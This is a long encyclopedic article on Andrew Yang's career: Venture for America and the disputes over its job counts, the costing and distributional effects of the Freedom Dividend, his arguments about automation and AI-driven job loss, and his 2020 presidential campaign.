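# Andrew Yang: Career, Campaigns and the Forward Party

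## Early career and Venture for America

Andrew Yang is an American entrepreneur, author and political organiser. In 2011 he founded Venture for America, a nonprofit that placed recent college graduates at startups in struggling cities. He then sought the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination, promising a universal basic income, which is a regular cash payment to everyone in a population with no means test or work requirement. His version, the Freedom Dividend, would have paid every American adult $1,000 a month. In 2021 he ran for mayor of New York City in a Democratic primary that used ranked-choice voting. Voters rank the candidates, and officials repeatedly eliminate whoever is in last place and move those ballots to their next choice until one candidate wins. The Intercept (2021) reported that Yang was eliminated in the third-to-last round. That autumn he left the Democrats and founded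 the Forward Party. Each of these ventures rested on a claim about what was wrong with the American economy or its politics. The earliest was that talented graduates would create jobs in cities that had lost them.

### From law to test preparation

Yang earned an economics degree from Brown University in 1996 and a law degree from Columbia in 1999, then joined Davis Polk & Wardwell, a large corporate law firm in New York. He quit out of boredom after five months, according to City & State's *Andrew Yang is more than New York City's "tech candidate"*, a March 2021 review of his professional record. Xconomy's *Venture for America Recruiting College Grads for Startup Jobs* (2011) puts his time there at six months and adds that he still owed $100,000 in law school debt.

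Yang left the firm to found a startup with a colleague, Jonathan Philips, who thought charities wasted money on galas and could raise it more cheaply through online auctions. In 2000 the two launched Stargiving, a website that auctioned meetings with celebrities for good causes. It folded in 2002. BloombergQuint's *Andrew Yang Hopes to Ride His Free-Money Plan to NYC's City Hall*, a 2021 profile, attributes the failure to the founders not knowing any celebrities and to the dot-com bubble having just burst. Yang went on to executive jobs at a content management company and at a healthcare startup that made medical records software. For extra money he taught classes at a small company that prepared students for the GMAT, the business school entrance test.

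Zeke Vanderhoek, the founder of the test-preparation company Manhattan Prep, left in 2006 to start a charter school and asked Yang to take over as chief executive. Over about five years, revenue rose from $2 million to more than $17 million, and the company added courses for more tests. Kaplan, a far larger test-preparation business, bought it in 2009. Yang earned several million dollars from the sale and stayed on as president. One former employee told City & State that Yang was a hands-on manager who took chances on people whose résumés did not quite fit the job.

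Yang's business record before politics consists of a company he co-founded, which failed, and an education company he took over and made much bigger. He told City & State that calling him a "tech guy" oversimplified his background.

### How Venture for America worked

While working at Manhattan Prep after the Great Recession, Yang saw young people borrowing heavily for business degrees despite few job prospects. When he toured colleges in the Midwest and the South, he also passed through regions much poorer than he had expected. He began to wonder whether he could steer graduates there.

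Yang announced Venture for America in July 2011 in an article titled *Introducing Venture for America*. He wrote that more than half of Harvard's 2010 graduates had gone into finance, consulting or law school, and fewer than 15% into industry. He believed that many students would rather work for a startup, and he listed four obstacles. Startups rarely recruit on campus because they hire only a few beginners at a time. Students have no easy way to find a suitable small company in another part of the country. Few classmates are making the same choice, so a student has nobody to ask for guidance. The job is also risky, and it lacks the training and path to promotion that a bank or consulting firm offers.

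Yang pointed to Teach for America, a nonprofit that places graduates as teachers in poor school districts, as evidence that an organisation could overcome such obstacles. The year before, it had drawn 46,000 applicants for 4,500 positions, and 12% of Ivy League seniors had applied. Yang wanted ambitious students to compete in the same way for jobs at startups in Detroit, Providence and New Orleans, where he had spent months meeting companies that were short of talent.

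Venture for America would recruit on campus, which startups could not do, and select graduates to train and place as "fellows." The fellows would spend five weeks with entrepreneurs and investors at a summer training camp at Brown, then work at a startup for two years. As a further incentive, Xconomy reported, the fellow who had done best would receive $100,000 in seed capital at the end of the two years.

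Venture for America aimed to create 100,000 American jobs by 2025. In *Venture for America*, an August post for the White House website, Yang (2011) wrote that fellows would create jobs by helping existing companies grow and, in some cases, by later founding their own. Neither the target nor the post specified how much of a startup's growth a fellow had to cause before the programme could claim the new jobs. The Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, described the original goal as helping the participating startups create 100,000 jobs in their own struggling areas, which adds a condition about place but still doesn't specify how much fellows had to contribute. Much of the later dispute over results stems from the lack of a rule for counting these jobs.

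Yang put $120,000 of his savings into Venture for America and was very good at raising more. Tony Hsieh, an online retail entrepreneur, gave $1 million to help revive Las Vegas. Mike Tarullo, a former senior vice president, told City & State that in the early days Yang did the campus recruiting himself, going practically door to door. The Obama administration named Yang a "Champion of Change" before any fellow had started work.

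The first class, in 2012, had 40 fellows. Model D's *First wave of Venture for America fellows land in Detroit* lists their destinations as Detroit, Cincinnati, Las Vegas, New Orleans and Providence, with 11 going to the Detroit area. The second class had 68, according to Brown University's *Venture for America returns to Brown* (2013). By 2021 the organisation was sending more than 100 fellows a year to 13 cities.

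That is healthy growth for a charity, but much less than the jobs target required. With 1,000 fellows, each would have had to account for an average of 100 jobs to meet it.

Yang stepped down as chief executive in 2017. By then he had lost confidence that entrepreneurship could match the scale of the problem, and he was turning to basic income.

### How many jobs?

Yang campaigned for president on the programme's record, calling himself "Mr. Job Creator" in New Hampshire and speaking of thousands of jobs. In a press release archived by The American Presidency Project, his campaign claimed more than 2,500 jobs over his six years in charge. In January 2020, ABC News' *Andrew Yang calls himself 'Mr. Job Creator'* compared such claims with the organisation's own website, which credited 129 companies founded by fellows with 365 jobs. Venture for America took the page down within a few hours of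 the reporters' questions. Its spokeswoman, Antonia Dean, said that the figure was out of date and the real one was much higher, but declined to supply it.

The figures differ so widely mostly because they count different jobs. The 365 covers only jobs at companies that fellows founded. Dean told ABC News that the organisation's metrics also included jobs at the more than 450 companies that had hosted fellows. City & State, drawing on a 2019 investigation by the technology site Recode, reports that the organisation reached a total of a few thousand by counting the jobs that a company created after employing a fellow. By that method, a startup that grew from ten staff when the fellow arrived to fifty a few years later would add forty jobs to the programme's total.

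This is hard to defend as a measure of what the fellows did. Startups that are recruiting usually expect to grow, and Yang wrote in his launch article that he had sought out promising companies hungry for talent. Many of them would have grown anyway and hired someone else for the fellow's job. To isolate the fellow's contribution, an evaluator would have to compare the hosts with similar startups that wanted a fellow but failed to get one. None of the totals in this dispute included such a comparison.

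Supporters of the programme also questioned how it counted jobs. Justin McLaughlin, whose Cleveland company AirCFO had worked with Venture for America for years, told ABC News that its fellows had helped the firm grow, but no more than its other hires had. John Dearie, president of the Center for American Entrepreneurship, praised the mission but called the counting method misleading, saying the credit belonged to the entrepreneurs who had risked starting the firms. Annelies Goger of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, compared the method with the rules for government job programmes, which may count only the people they place directly, with wage records or payslips as proof, and not other jobs at the same firm.

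Under Goger's rule, the programme could still claim the fellows' own jobs. It had supported about 1,000 fellows by 2019. Most of them would surely have found work without it, but perhaps not in Cleveland or Birmingham. Counting only fellow-founded companies has the opposite fault to the organisation's method, because it gives no credit for the first of the two routes Yang had described, even though some hosts plainly valued the fellows' help.

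The New York Times gave the lowest figure in 2021, when Yang was running for mayor. In the passage Political Wire quotes, the newspaper reported that about 150 people were working at alumni-founded companies in the cities the programme had targeted. It found that only a small fraction of alumni had started companies, and that most of those companies had closed or moved to established hubs such as Silicon Valley.

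ABC News's figure of 365 and the Times's figure of 150 measure different things. ABC News reported jobs created, with no restriction to particular cities. The Times counted people at work on a given date and only in the target cities, so a company that began in Detroit and now employs fifty people in San Francisco adds nothing to its figure. The difference therefore does not show that more than half of the jobs vanished within a year, as some later summaries have suggested. The 150 is the better test of the promise to revive particular places, but it understates the total number of jobs that alumni companies have created.

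Yang's mayoral campaign rejected the Times's figure of 365 jobs and said that the programme had created 4,000, though not necessarily in smaller cities, BloombergQuint reported. That is a significant concession, because the programme was meant to create jobs in those cities. Both figures are also far below the original goal of 100,000 jobs, at less than half of one percent and 4% respectively. Yang has since acknowledged that the target was unrealistic, but he told Recode that an organisation needs a very aggressive goal if it is to have a high ceiling. That may well be good advice for a founder trying to raise money, but it does not help a candidate who offers the results as a qualification for office.

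Venture for America told ABC News that it was changing how it assessed its impact, and by 2021 it no longer tracked job creation as a measure of success.

### The case for the programme

The best defence of Venture for America is about the people it brought to cities, not the number of jobs it created. Howard Husock, then a vice president of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, made this case during the presidential campaign in *Andrew Yang Shouldn't Retreat from His Past Success in Revitalizing Depressed Cities*. He wrote that Yang was wrong to play the programme down, and pointed out that 51% of fellows still lived in the cities where they had served (Recode's figure was 52%). Husock argued that cities prosper when they have skilled workers and talented founders, and that an influx of such people could do more for declining cities than decades of public subsidies to lure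 businesses had done. He cited the Harvard economist Edward Glaeser on how much differences in education now widen the gap between cities, and gave the example of Seattle, where Amazon and Microsoft grew locally rather than being recruited from elsewhere.

Keeping half of the fellows is an achievement if most would otherwise have gone to New York or San Francisco, which seems likely for graduates with their choice of employers. But the numbers are too small to support Husock's conclusion. A thousand fellows across 14 cities is about 70 per city, so if half stay, each city gains about 35 educated residents over most of a decade. Glaeser's work, by contrast, concerns the education of whole urban workforces. BloombergQuint similarly judged that the forces that had emptied these places were too large for a few hundred elite graduates to reverse.

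The benefits to fellows are easier to see. Chisom Uche, who worked in St. Louis from 2014 to 2016, told City & State that he did not come from a wealthy family and that the programme had made a risky career less risky by giving him a network in the city and some help in finding another job if his startup failed. Cynthia Plotch and Jamie Norwood met as fellows in 2015 and later founded Winx Health, a women's health company, with a grant and advice from the organisation. Norwood says in *Inside the Collapse of Venture for America*, an investigation into the organisation's last years, that the company would not exist without Venture for America.

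It is uncertain how typical they are. In its late years, Venture for America stated on its website, in *Our Mission*, that 24% of fellows had started businesses and that fellows had raised more than $960 million in investment. Its last chief executive said that fellows and alumni were four times as likely as their peers to start a venture. But the programme accepted only around a tenth of applicants and attracted people who already wanted to be entrepreneurs, so one would expect a high rate of company founding among them even if the training had no effect.

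### Who the fellows were

The selection process drew a separate complaint. Under Yang, the organisation gave each applicant a score for the college they had attended. The Week's *Andrew Yang's nonprofit used metric that disadvantaged applicants from historically Black colleges* relays the Times's finding, from internal records, that the scoring favoured Ivy League graduates. It put virtually all historically Black colleges, founded to educate Black Americans during segregation, in the lowest tier, even when U.S. News & World Report, which publishes the best-known American college rankings, placed them above other institutions. Former employees said the organisation abandoned the metric after Yang left in 2017. The Times did not give acceptance rates by race, so outsiders cannot tell how many applicants the score excluded.

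Yang has acknowledged that the early classes were mostly white and male, and told City & State that he was among the first to call for broader recruiting. Two former fellows said that Yang wanted more diversity but talked about not wanting to lower standards, as if greater diversity would mean lower standards. Yang's spokespeople did not comment on their account. Uche had a better experience. When he and other fellows proposed a support group for people of color in 2014, while Yang was still in charge, the organisation backed it and helped pay for a trip to a conference for Black technology workers. By 2020, more than half of the incoming class identified as members of a racial or ethnic minority.

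Some fellows also doubted that the programme understood the cities it meant to revive. One told City & State that it never put much emphasis on attending community meetings or getting to know the city council. Another called Yang's approach hands-off and dismissive, saying he had designed a single scheme for 11 very different cities. The organisation later hired a community director for each city, which suggests that it accepted some of the criticism.

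### Closure and the Ember Fellowship

Venture for America shut down in August 2024, a year before its deadline for creating 100,000 jobs. Carrie Murphy, who had become chief executive that May, blamed the economy. She said venture capital for the partner startups had dried up, which had cut both the organisation's revenue and the number of places for fellows (Felts, 2024, *Venture for America abruptly closes*).

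Venture for America's job placements and income fell together because partner companies paid it $5,000 for each fellow they hired full-time. *Inside the Collapse of Venture for America* describes this fee as a crucial source of income. When startups hired less, the organisation collected less in fees. In 2023 it tried to repair its finances by asking companies to pay in advance, but fewer companies signed up as a result, so fewer fellows found work and income fell further.

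In the spring of 2023, Venture for America's job portal opened with 15 vacancies for a class that would grow to more than 100 people. Gabriella Rudnik, a fellow that year, estimated that fewer than half of the class had jobs when training began in July, compared with about 80% in earlier years. The organisation had always set a November deadline for finding a position, but had usually given extra help to fellows who missed it. This time it expelled at least 40 such fellows, according to former fellows who tracked the departures from the group's messaging channel.

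Venture for America still kept recruiting. A former director recalled that staff used prepaid cards on recruiting trips for the class of 2024 because the corporate cards had stopped working. Paul Ford, one of the recruits, said some of them had turned down six-figure salaries. The new class was still in summer training in mid-July. On August 6 the organisation dismissed its staff, whose number *Venture for America closes its doors after 13 years* (Ballard, 2024) put at 15. Most of the 2024 fellows still had no placement. Regina Sosa, a 2023 fellow in Kansas City, told Felts that fellows knew of the internal troubles but learned of the closure at the same time as the public. Sosa still defended the programme as one of the few national organisations that offered young founders training, funding and a community, and said the city was losing an economic development tool.

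Yang had left Venture for America seven years earlier, and other people made its decisions in 2023 and 2024. But its model was still largely his, and it depended on startups having money to hire.

In 2025 Venture for America alumni and former staff started a successor, the Ember Fellowship. Hypepotamus, a technology news site in Atlanta, reports that it borrows from Venture for America's methods but operates independently, under that organisation's founding chief operating officer. The first fellows were to start in 2026 in Atlanta, Birmingham, Detroit and Baltimore. As in Venture for America, fellows spend two years at a startup, but the training camp beforehand lasts two weeks instead of five. The Ember Fellowship advertises three job openings for every fellow.

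## Automation, basic income and artificial intelligence

By the end of his time at Venture for America, Yang thought automation was displacing tens of thousands of workers in the same states where the organization was helping to create some jobs. In *Yes, robots are stealing your jobs*, Yang (2019) compared the organization's work to pouring water into a bathtub with a giant hole in the bottom.

Yang found a remedy in two books. In *Rise of the Robots* (2015), the software entrepreneur Martin Ford argued that machines would take over both skilled and routine work and that governments would have to guarantee people an income. In *Raising the Floor* (2016), Andy Stern, a former president of the Service Employees International Union, proposed paying every adult under 65 $1,000 a month. By Yang's account, he asked Stern over lunch who was going to run for president on the idea, and decided to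 run himself when Stern said nobody was.

### The argument of *The War on Normal People*

Yang published *The War on Normal People* in April 2018, after his campaign had begun. Its argument starts with the loss of factory jobs. The Yang2020 campaign's summary, *The Freedom Dividend, Defined*, attributes the loss of four million manufacturing jobs since 2000 to technology. Many of the people who lost those jobs never worked again. About half of the Michigan workers who left the workforce between 2003 and 2013 went on disability benefits.

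Yang then argued that the same thing was about to happen to the most common jobs in the country. In an interview with Clarke (2018), he listed retail workers, call centre workers, fast food workers and truck drivers, and said the trend would continue whichever party held the White House. Retail employed one in ten working Americans. Trucking employed 3.5 million drivers, and by the campaign's count another 12 million people worked in the truck stops and motels that served them. Yang used "robots" loosely, to include software that replaces a help desk and even a shopping mall that closes because its customers have moved online.

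Yang favoured cash over retraining because, he argued, retraining had already failed. Only 37% of people in the main federal programme for displaced factory workers ended up in the field they had trained for. In a Michigan scheme, a third of participants were still unemployed afterwards, compared with 40% of similar workers who had not enrolled. This was a modest gain, though the campaign presented it as a failure. Many displaced workers were middle-aged and in poor health, and the new job might disappear before the course ended. Cash avoids these problems, and no official has to decide whether automation caused a shop to close. It also keeps up demand, since businesses need customers with money. In Carnegie Council's *The Case for Universal Basic Income, with Andrew Yang* (2018), he called the payment a dividend to the people as owners of the country.

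The predicted pace of job losses is the weakest part of Yang's automation argument. His campaign page opens by saying that one in three American workers is "at risk" of losing their job within 12 years, but a few lines later it says experts predict that a third *will* lose their jobs. The second claim is much stronger. A job is at risk if a machine could do much of it, but an employer still has to find the machine cheaper, and the worker may move to other tasks.

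### Robots or imports?

Economists mostly criticized the first step of Yang's argument, his claim that automation was to blame for lost manufacturing jobs. He made that claim in a televised debate in October 2019, where Senator Elizabeth Warren blamed trade instead. Afterward, he defended it with a study that attributed 88% of factory job losses between 2000 and 2010 to automation. Michael Hicks and Srikant Devaraj of Ball State University had calculated that figure by estimating how many workers factories would have needed in 2010 if productivity had stayed at its 2000 level. But productivity also rises when a company shuts its least efficient plant or buys parts from abroad, so the method can attribute job losses to automation when imports caused them.

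*Making Andrew Yang Smarter* (2019), from the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a left-leaning Washington think tank, notes that the trade deficit grew from 3% of GDP to almost 6% in the years when the jobs disappeared. The country had lost very few manufacturing jobs between 1970 and 2000, and it gained a few after 2010. An explanation based on automation has to account for why it did so little damage before 2000 and stopped doing it in 2010. The economists Katharine Abraham and Melissa Kearney found that Chinese competition had more than double the effect of robots on employment, according to the Maryland Population Research Center's *Melissa Kearney and Katharine Abraham's paper featured in The Hill*. A Slate article excerpted in Slashdot's *Is Andrew Yang Wrong About Robots Taking Our Jobs?* put the jobs lost to robots at 360,000 to 670,000. That is far fewer than four million,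 though industrial robots are only one kind of automation.

If machines were replacing workers quickly, output per hour should have been rising quickly, but CEPR's *Andrew Yang Is Wrong* (2019) put productivity growth at 1.3% a year since 2005, compared with 3% in both the postwar boom and the decade before 2005.

Yang's published reply drew mostly on what he had seen. He wrote that he had met displaced workers and that GDP and the unemployment rate missed their situation, including rising disability claims, suicides and overdoses, and falling life expectancy. These harms are real, but they don't show that automation was the cause, because a town that lost its factory to Chinese imports would have all of them too. He gave a better answer on a New York Times podcast. According to a column republished by Pulse Nigeria, he suggested that automation was for now holding down wages and pushing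 people out of jobs. That could be consistent with slow productivity growth if displaced workers crowd into low-paid service jobs where they produce less. But BloombergQuint's *Andrew Yang's Math on the Robot Takeover Doesn't Check Out* observed that the share of prime-age Americans in work was near its record and that typical full-time earnings had been rising unusually fast.

The critics made the stronger case about the past, but several were careful not to extend it to the future. BloombergQuint accepted that machines might one day make workers obsolete and welcomed the basic income proposal. Brookings (2019), whose automation report the debate moderator had cited, argued that other forces also hurt workers but that this was no reason to ignore the threat from automation. A basic income would also pay the same amount whether someone lost a job to automation or to foreign competition.

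### The Freedom Dividend

Only US citizens over 18 would have received the Freedom Dividend, and payments were to start in January 2021.

Under Yang's plan, people had to choose between the dividend and certain existing benefits, namely food stamps, cash welfare, nutrition support for mothers and infants, and Supplemental Security Income (a means-tested payment for people who are old or disabled). Other benefits "stacked," meaning that people could receive them along with the dividend, including Social Security retirement payments, veterans' disability benefits and the disability insurance that workers earn through their contributions.

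Most of the new money was to come from a value-added tax (VAT), which businesses pay at each stage of production and sale. Under a 10% VAT, a factory that sells a table to a shop for $100 owes $10. If the shop then sells the table for $150, it owes $15 minus the $10 the factory paid, or $5. The government collects $15 in all, and each company has a reason to keep records of what its suppliers paid. Yang2020's *Value-Added Tax* set the rate at 10%, half the European level, with lower rates or exemptions for staples and higher rates for luxuries. Yang liked the tax because it applies to sales, which a company like Amazon can't shift overseas the way it shifts profits, and because a government can't collect income tax from software.

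The Harvard economist Greg Mankiw preferred this plan to Warren's proposed wealth tax. He listed ways for rich families to escape the wealth tax, such as divorcing and giving money to adult children, and thought Yang's plan far more workable.

### What it would cost

Yang's plan would have paid $12,000 a year to adult citizens only. Kyle Pomerleau, then at the Tax Foundation, a Washington research group, used a count of 236 million adult citizens, which gives an annual cost of $2.8 trillion. Paying all 253.2 million adults in the United States would have cost about $3.04 trillion. The whole federal budget was then about $4 trillion.

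A much lower figure that also circulates, $1.3 trillion, comes from Yang's book. In the passage quoted in OnTheIssues' *Andrew Yang Welfare + Poverty*, it is the *additional* cost on top of existing welfare programmes, most of which the plan would absorb. The book's version also stopped at age 64, as Stern's had, while the campaign's had no upper limit. Pomerleau's analysis also includes a figure of $1.3 trillion, but it refers to revenue from the taxes Yang proposed.

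In *Does Andrew Yang's "Freedom Dividend" Proposal Add Up?*, Pomerleau checked the campaign's financing item by item. The campaign's estimates and Pomerleau's compare as follows, in billions of dollars a year.

| Source of money | Campaign | Pomerleau |
|---|---|---|
| 10% VAT | 800 | 952 |
| Taxes on payroll, carbon, financial trades and capital gains | the remainder | 338 |
| Overlap with existing benefits | 500–600 | 151 |
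| Savings on health care, prisons and homelessness | 100–200 or more | not counted |
| Effect of economic growth on revenue | 800–900 | −124 |

The campaign's first four numbered items add up to between $2.2 trillion and $2.5 trillion, so the other taxes would have to supply $300 billion to $600 billion. Pomerleau's $338 billion would barely be enough, and only if every other estimate were at the top of its range. Pomerleau himself estimates that the plan would fall short by about $1.5 trillion a year, assuming a VAT on nearly everything. Exempting groceries and clothing, as Yang promised, would widen the gap.

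Most of the disagreement comes from different estimates of growth. The campaign relied on a Roosevelt Institute projection that a basic income of this size would enlarge the economy by around 13%, but that projection assumed that the government borrowed the money. When the institute assumed that households paid for the programme through taxes, its standard model showed no growth. Yang planned to fund his programme mainly through taxes, so the projection doesn't apply to it. Pomerleau expected the economy to shrink by 3% because higher taxes on work would lead people to work less.

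Pomerleau also calculated that the plan would balance with a payment of $750 a month and a VAT of 22%. This version is a serious proposal but harder to campaign on, because it combines a roughly European tax rate with three-quarters of the promised payment.

### Who would gain and who might lose

Most adults would have gained money overall. The campaign pointed out that a person would have to spend $120,000 a year on taxed goods before a 10% VAT cancelled out the $12,000 annual payment. This is correct for someone with no existing benefits to give up.

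Someone who spends $20,000 a year and receives $900 a month in benefits that can't be combined with the dividend would gain $100 a month, or $1,200 a year, by switching to it. If prices rise by the full amount of the VAT and nothing is exempt, the same spending costs $2,000 more, leaving this person $800 worse off. Keeping the old benefits doesn't help, because prices rise anyway and there is no dividend to offset the increase. The break-even point is $12,000 of taxed spending, compared with $120,000 for someone who gains the full dividend. If half of the spending goes on exempt staples, the VAT costs $1,000 and the switch leaves a gain of $200.

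Food stamps and other benefits rise with family size, but the Freedom Dividend would pay a fixed amount per adult. A single parent of three would get the same $1,000 a month as a single person with no children, and would often have to give up more in existing benefits to get it.

Hartley and Garfinkel (2020) of Columbia University tested this in *Comparing Recent Income Maintenance Proposals*. They simulated the plan on census survey data, with a 10% VAT and a carbon tax, and assumed that each family took the larger of the dividend and its existing benefits. Overall poverty fell sharply, to around 7% or 8%. Child poverty also fell, but by less than under either of the two cheaper plans they examined, one of which was an expanded child tax credit costing $91 billion, about a thirtieth of the dividend's cost. Deep child poverty, defined as family income below half the poverty line, increased.

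They may have overstated the losses somewhat, because they counted housing subsidies among the benefits families would give up, and Pomerleau's list does not include housing. The direction of the result is still plausible, because a family that lives almost entirely on benefits gains little or nothing from the swap and faces higher prices.

The campaign's general defence was that staples would be exempt and that competition would stop businesses from passing on the whole tax. Exemptions and competition would reduce the loss, but not eliminate it, for families whose benefits are already worth about as much as the dividend. When a voter asked Yang in WNYC's *'A Game Changer'* whether wealthier people and corporations should carry more of the burden, he agreed, but said that corporations were gaming the existing tax system. Santens, a basic income advocate, stressed that people could choose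 to keep their benefits.

Supporters had their own estimate from Max Ghenis of the UBI Center, a think tank that studies basic income. *Andrew Yang's UBI problem*, in The Week, reports that he found most people on benefits would see their cash rise by at least 5%, including at least 85% of those with incomes under $10,000. This is consistent with the Columbia result, because a plan can help the great majority of poor people and still hurt some of the poorest children. Yang could have prevented much of that harm by adding a payment for each child.

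### What cash trials found

The campaign also said that giving people cash did not make them work less, except for new mothers and students. Two American trials have since tested this claim.

In Stockton, California, organisers picked 125 people at random from low-income neighbourhoods in 2019 and gave them $500 a month for two years. After one year, the share of recipients working full-time had risen from 28% to 40%, while the comparison group's share had risen from 32% to 37%. *Andrew Yang's ideas are better than you think* (Noahpinion) called the trial a success and noted that recipients also felt better emotionally and thought more about their future. But with only 125 recipients, the rise in full-time work amounts to a dozen or so people.

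OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman of OpenAI helped to fund, ran a far larger trial. For three years it paid 1,000 lower-income adults in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month, the amount Yang had proposed, and paid a comparison group of 2,000 others $50 a month. Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues reported in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) that those who received $1,000 were about two percentage points less likely to have a job and worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week. The drop was small, but it contradicts the campaign's claim.

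Neither trial closely resembles the Freedom Dividend as a whole. The money for the payments came from outside, so recipients paid no VAT to fund them, and they knew the payments would end.

### From truck drivers to office workers

Yang warned in 2019 that advanced degrees would not protect accountants or lawyers from automation, but his main example was truck drivers. In South Park Commons' *Is AI about to Tear Society Apart?*, an interview with a technology investor, he explains why chatbots have now put coders more at risk than truck drivers. A driverless truck has to handle real roads, while a language model can write code on the programmer's own screen.

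In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Yang signed the letter. Fortune (2023) reported that he wanted to use the time for "meaningful conversations" about the effects of AI. In Fox Business' *Former presidential candidate warns AI could ‘destroy us’*, he argued that the companies were in a race, and that bad things happen when everyone tries to go as fast as possible.

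Three years later, Yang sounded resigned. In *The End of the Office*, an essay from February 2026, he dismissed the idea that politicians would ban AI before they let millions lose their jobs: "The genie is out of the bottle." He was predicting what politicians would do, and did not say that a ban would be wrong. In June, in Fortune's *I cannot believe how pathetic our leadership has been on AI* (2026), he was still attacking the country's leaders for failing to act, and questioned whether the damage could be reversed.

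In the essay, Yang predicted that millions of white-collar workers would lose their jobs within 12 to 18 months. He expected the country's 70 million white-collar jobs to shrink by 20% to 50%, or 14 million to 35 million, over "the next several years." He thought competition would drive the cuts, because once one company shed staff, investors would punish rivals that didn't. He quoted the head of a listed technology company who was firing 15% of its workers and expected to cut another 20% two years later and 20% again two years after that, which would leave the company with a little over half its staff. Yang also predicted a surge in personal bankruptcies, emptier city centres and graduates who could not find work. Fore (2026) noted in Fortune that some executives, including Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic, had issued similar warnings.

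His remedy still began with basic income, but in March 2026 he added a change to the tax system. He argued on CNBC that taxes discourage whatever they fall on, so the government should stop taxing labour and tax AI instead. Individual income taxes raised $2.6 trillion in 2025, more than half of federal revenue. Angelo (2026), in *Ex-presidential candidate Andrew Yang says it’s time to ‘stop taxing labor’*, reports an objection from Zak Kidd, the founder of an AI company, who thinks it is too hard to separate the AI's part of a piece of work from the human's. Yang's earlier VAT proposal avoided this difficulty because a VAT taxes the sale, regardless of whether a person or an AI did the work.

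The 18 months run until August 2027, so the forecast of millions of lost jobs could still come true. Angelo reported that unemployment rose to 4.4% and employers shed 91,000 jobs in the month Yang published the essay. Neither figure separates office work from other work, or layoffs caused by AI from other layoffs.

Several technology companies attributed large layoffs to AI. Block, the payments company run by Jack Dorsey, cut nearly half of its workforce that February and cited productivity gains from AI. But Altman warned that some companies were "AI washing," or blaming AI for layoffs that had another cause. If investors reward staff cuts, as Yang argued, executives also have a motive to present ordinary layoffs as progress with AI.

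## The presidential and mayoral campaigns

Yang ran for office twice and lost both times, despite attracting wide attention. His presidential campaign raised more than $42 million but won no delegates to the Democratic convention. In 2021 he entered the New York mayoral primary as its best-known candidate and finished fourth. Many supporters blamed his presidential defeat on journalists ignoring him. Journalists covered his mayoral campaign almost daily, and Yang came to think that coverage was unfair.

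### From a podcast to the debates

Yang filed to run for president on November 6, 2017, more than two years before the first votes. His first few staff worked from an apartment his mother owned. In 2018 he made seven trips to Iowa and six to New Hampshire, the first two states to vote, but the national press mostly overlooked him.

In February 2019, Joe Rogan interviewed Yang on one of the country's most popular podcasts. Brian Yang, a friend and fundraiser who is not related to him, told BloombergQuint that donations started pouring in the next day. This helped Yang because the Democratic National Committee had offered places in its first debates to candidates with at least 65,000 donors. A rule based on the number of donors suited a candidate whose online supporters gave small amounts. Yang passed the mark on March 11. His average donation that quarter was $17.92.

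Yang's fans called themselves the Yang Gang and spread his ideas through jokes and videos. Some early support came from far-right forums, and Yang disavowed it.

He also used the Freedom Dividend to recruit supporters. At the September debate he promised $1,000 a month for a year to ten families chosen through an online raffle. Within three days the campaign had raised $1 million and collected more than 450,000 email addresses, over 90% of them new. Some campaign finance experts doubted that a candidate could legally give away donors' money like this. Yang replied that he had consulted lawyers, and that giving the money to consultants would not have drawn the same scrutiny.

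Yang's presidential campaign took in $1.8 million in the first quarter of 2019 (it had announced $1.7 million), $2.8 million in the second, $9.9 million in the third and $16.5 million in the fourth, according to federal filings compiled in ProPublica's *Friends Of Andrew Yang*. The third-quarter total was close to Senator Kamala Harris's $11.6 million and well above Senator Cory Booker's $6 million. But on the day Yang announced that total, a Monmouth University poll had him at 2%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Andrew Yang’s 2020 presidential campaign reports raising $10 million in third quarter*.

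By the end of November 2019, Yang's presidential campaign counted more than 300,000 donors. That many people can fund a national campaign, but they equal about 1% of the more than 30 million who voted in the 2020 Democratic primaries.

### Did the media ignore him?

Yang appeared in seven debates, all six held in 2019 and one in February 2020. In five of the 2019 debates, he had less speaking time than any other candidate. He spoke for just under three minutes in the first debate, and the moderators of the November debate took half an hour to call on him. He then refused to appear on MSNBC, which had hosted the November debate, until late December.

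His supporters had a good case that he was getting less than his share of coverage and speaking time. The New York Times found that cable news gave him some of the least coverage of any candidate, although he was polling better than most of the field. Business Insider compared candidates' speaking time with their poll standing and found that Yang had the largest shortfall.

Yang's national support peaked at around 3%, so even a fair share of television coverage would have been small. Supporters could argue that the lack of coverage kept his polling low, but by the autumn he could afford to buy his own airtime. His campaign manager, Graumann (2019), told supporters in November, in *2020 Democratic Race Wide Open, Andrew Yang Beginning to Break Out*, that the campaign had just launched its first television advertising in Iowa, at a cost of at least $1 million. He also cited an October poll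 that put Yang at 5% there. The campaign spent $19.3 million in the last quarter of 2019 and another $7 million in January, when Yang appeared at 78 events in Iowa. On caucus night, 5.1% of Iowa caucus-goers made him their first choice.

Graumann also pointed to a New York Times poll in which Yang led Joe Biden by seven points among Iowans under 45. But nationally, about three-quarters of Yang's supporters were under 45, so he had little support among the older voters who cast most primary ballots.

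### Iowa and New Hampshire

Iowa Democrats gathered in precinct meetings and stood in groups for their candidates. In most precincts, a group needed 15% of the people in the room to be "viable." Members of a smaller group could join another candidate's group, persuade enough people to join theirs, or go home. Party officials counted the people in each group before and after these changes.

Yang had 8,914 supporters in the first count and 1,758, or 1.0% of the total, in the second. He lost four-fifths of his supporters because a candidate with 5% support across a state will fall short of the required 15% in nearly every precinct. The votes he kept presumably came from precincts where his supporters were clustered.

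The rule made Yang's result look much worse, but he would have lost the nomination without it. He probably would not have won a delegate either, because the party also required about 15% of the vote, statewide or in a congressional district, to award any national delegates. New Hampshire voted eight days later by ordinary ballot, with no reshuffle, and Yang did worse there than in Iowa's first count, with 8,318 votes, or 2.8%. By then the campaign had dismissed 130 staff. He withdrew that night, February 11, 2020, and endorsed Biden a month later.

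Andy Stern, whose book had helped persuade Yang to run, told BloombergQuint that many people had set the table for basic income, "but Andrew served the meal."

### Humanity Forward

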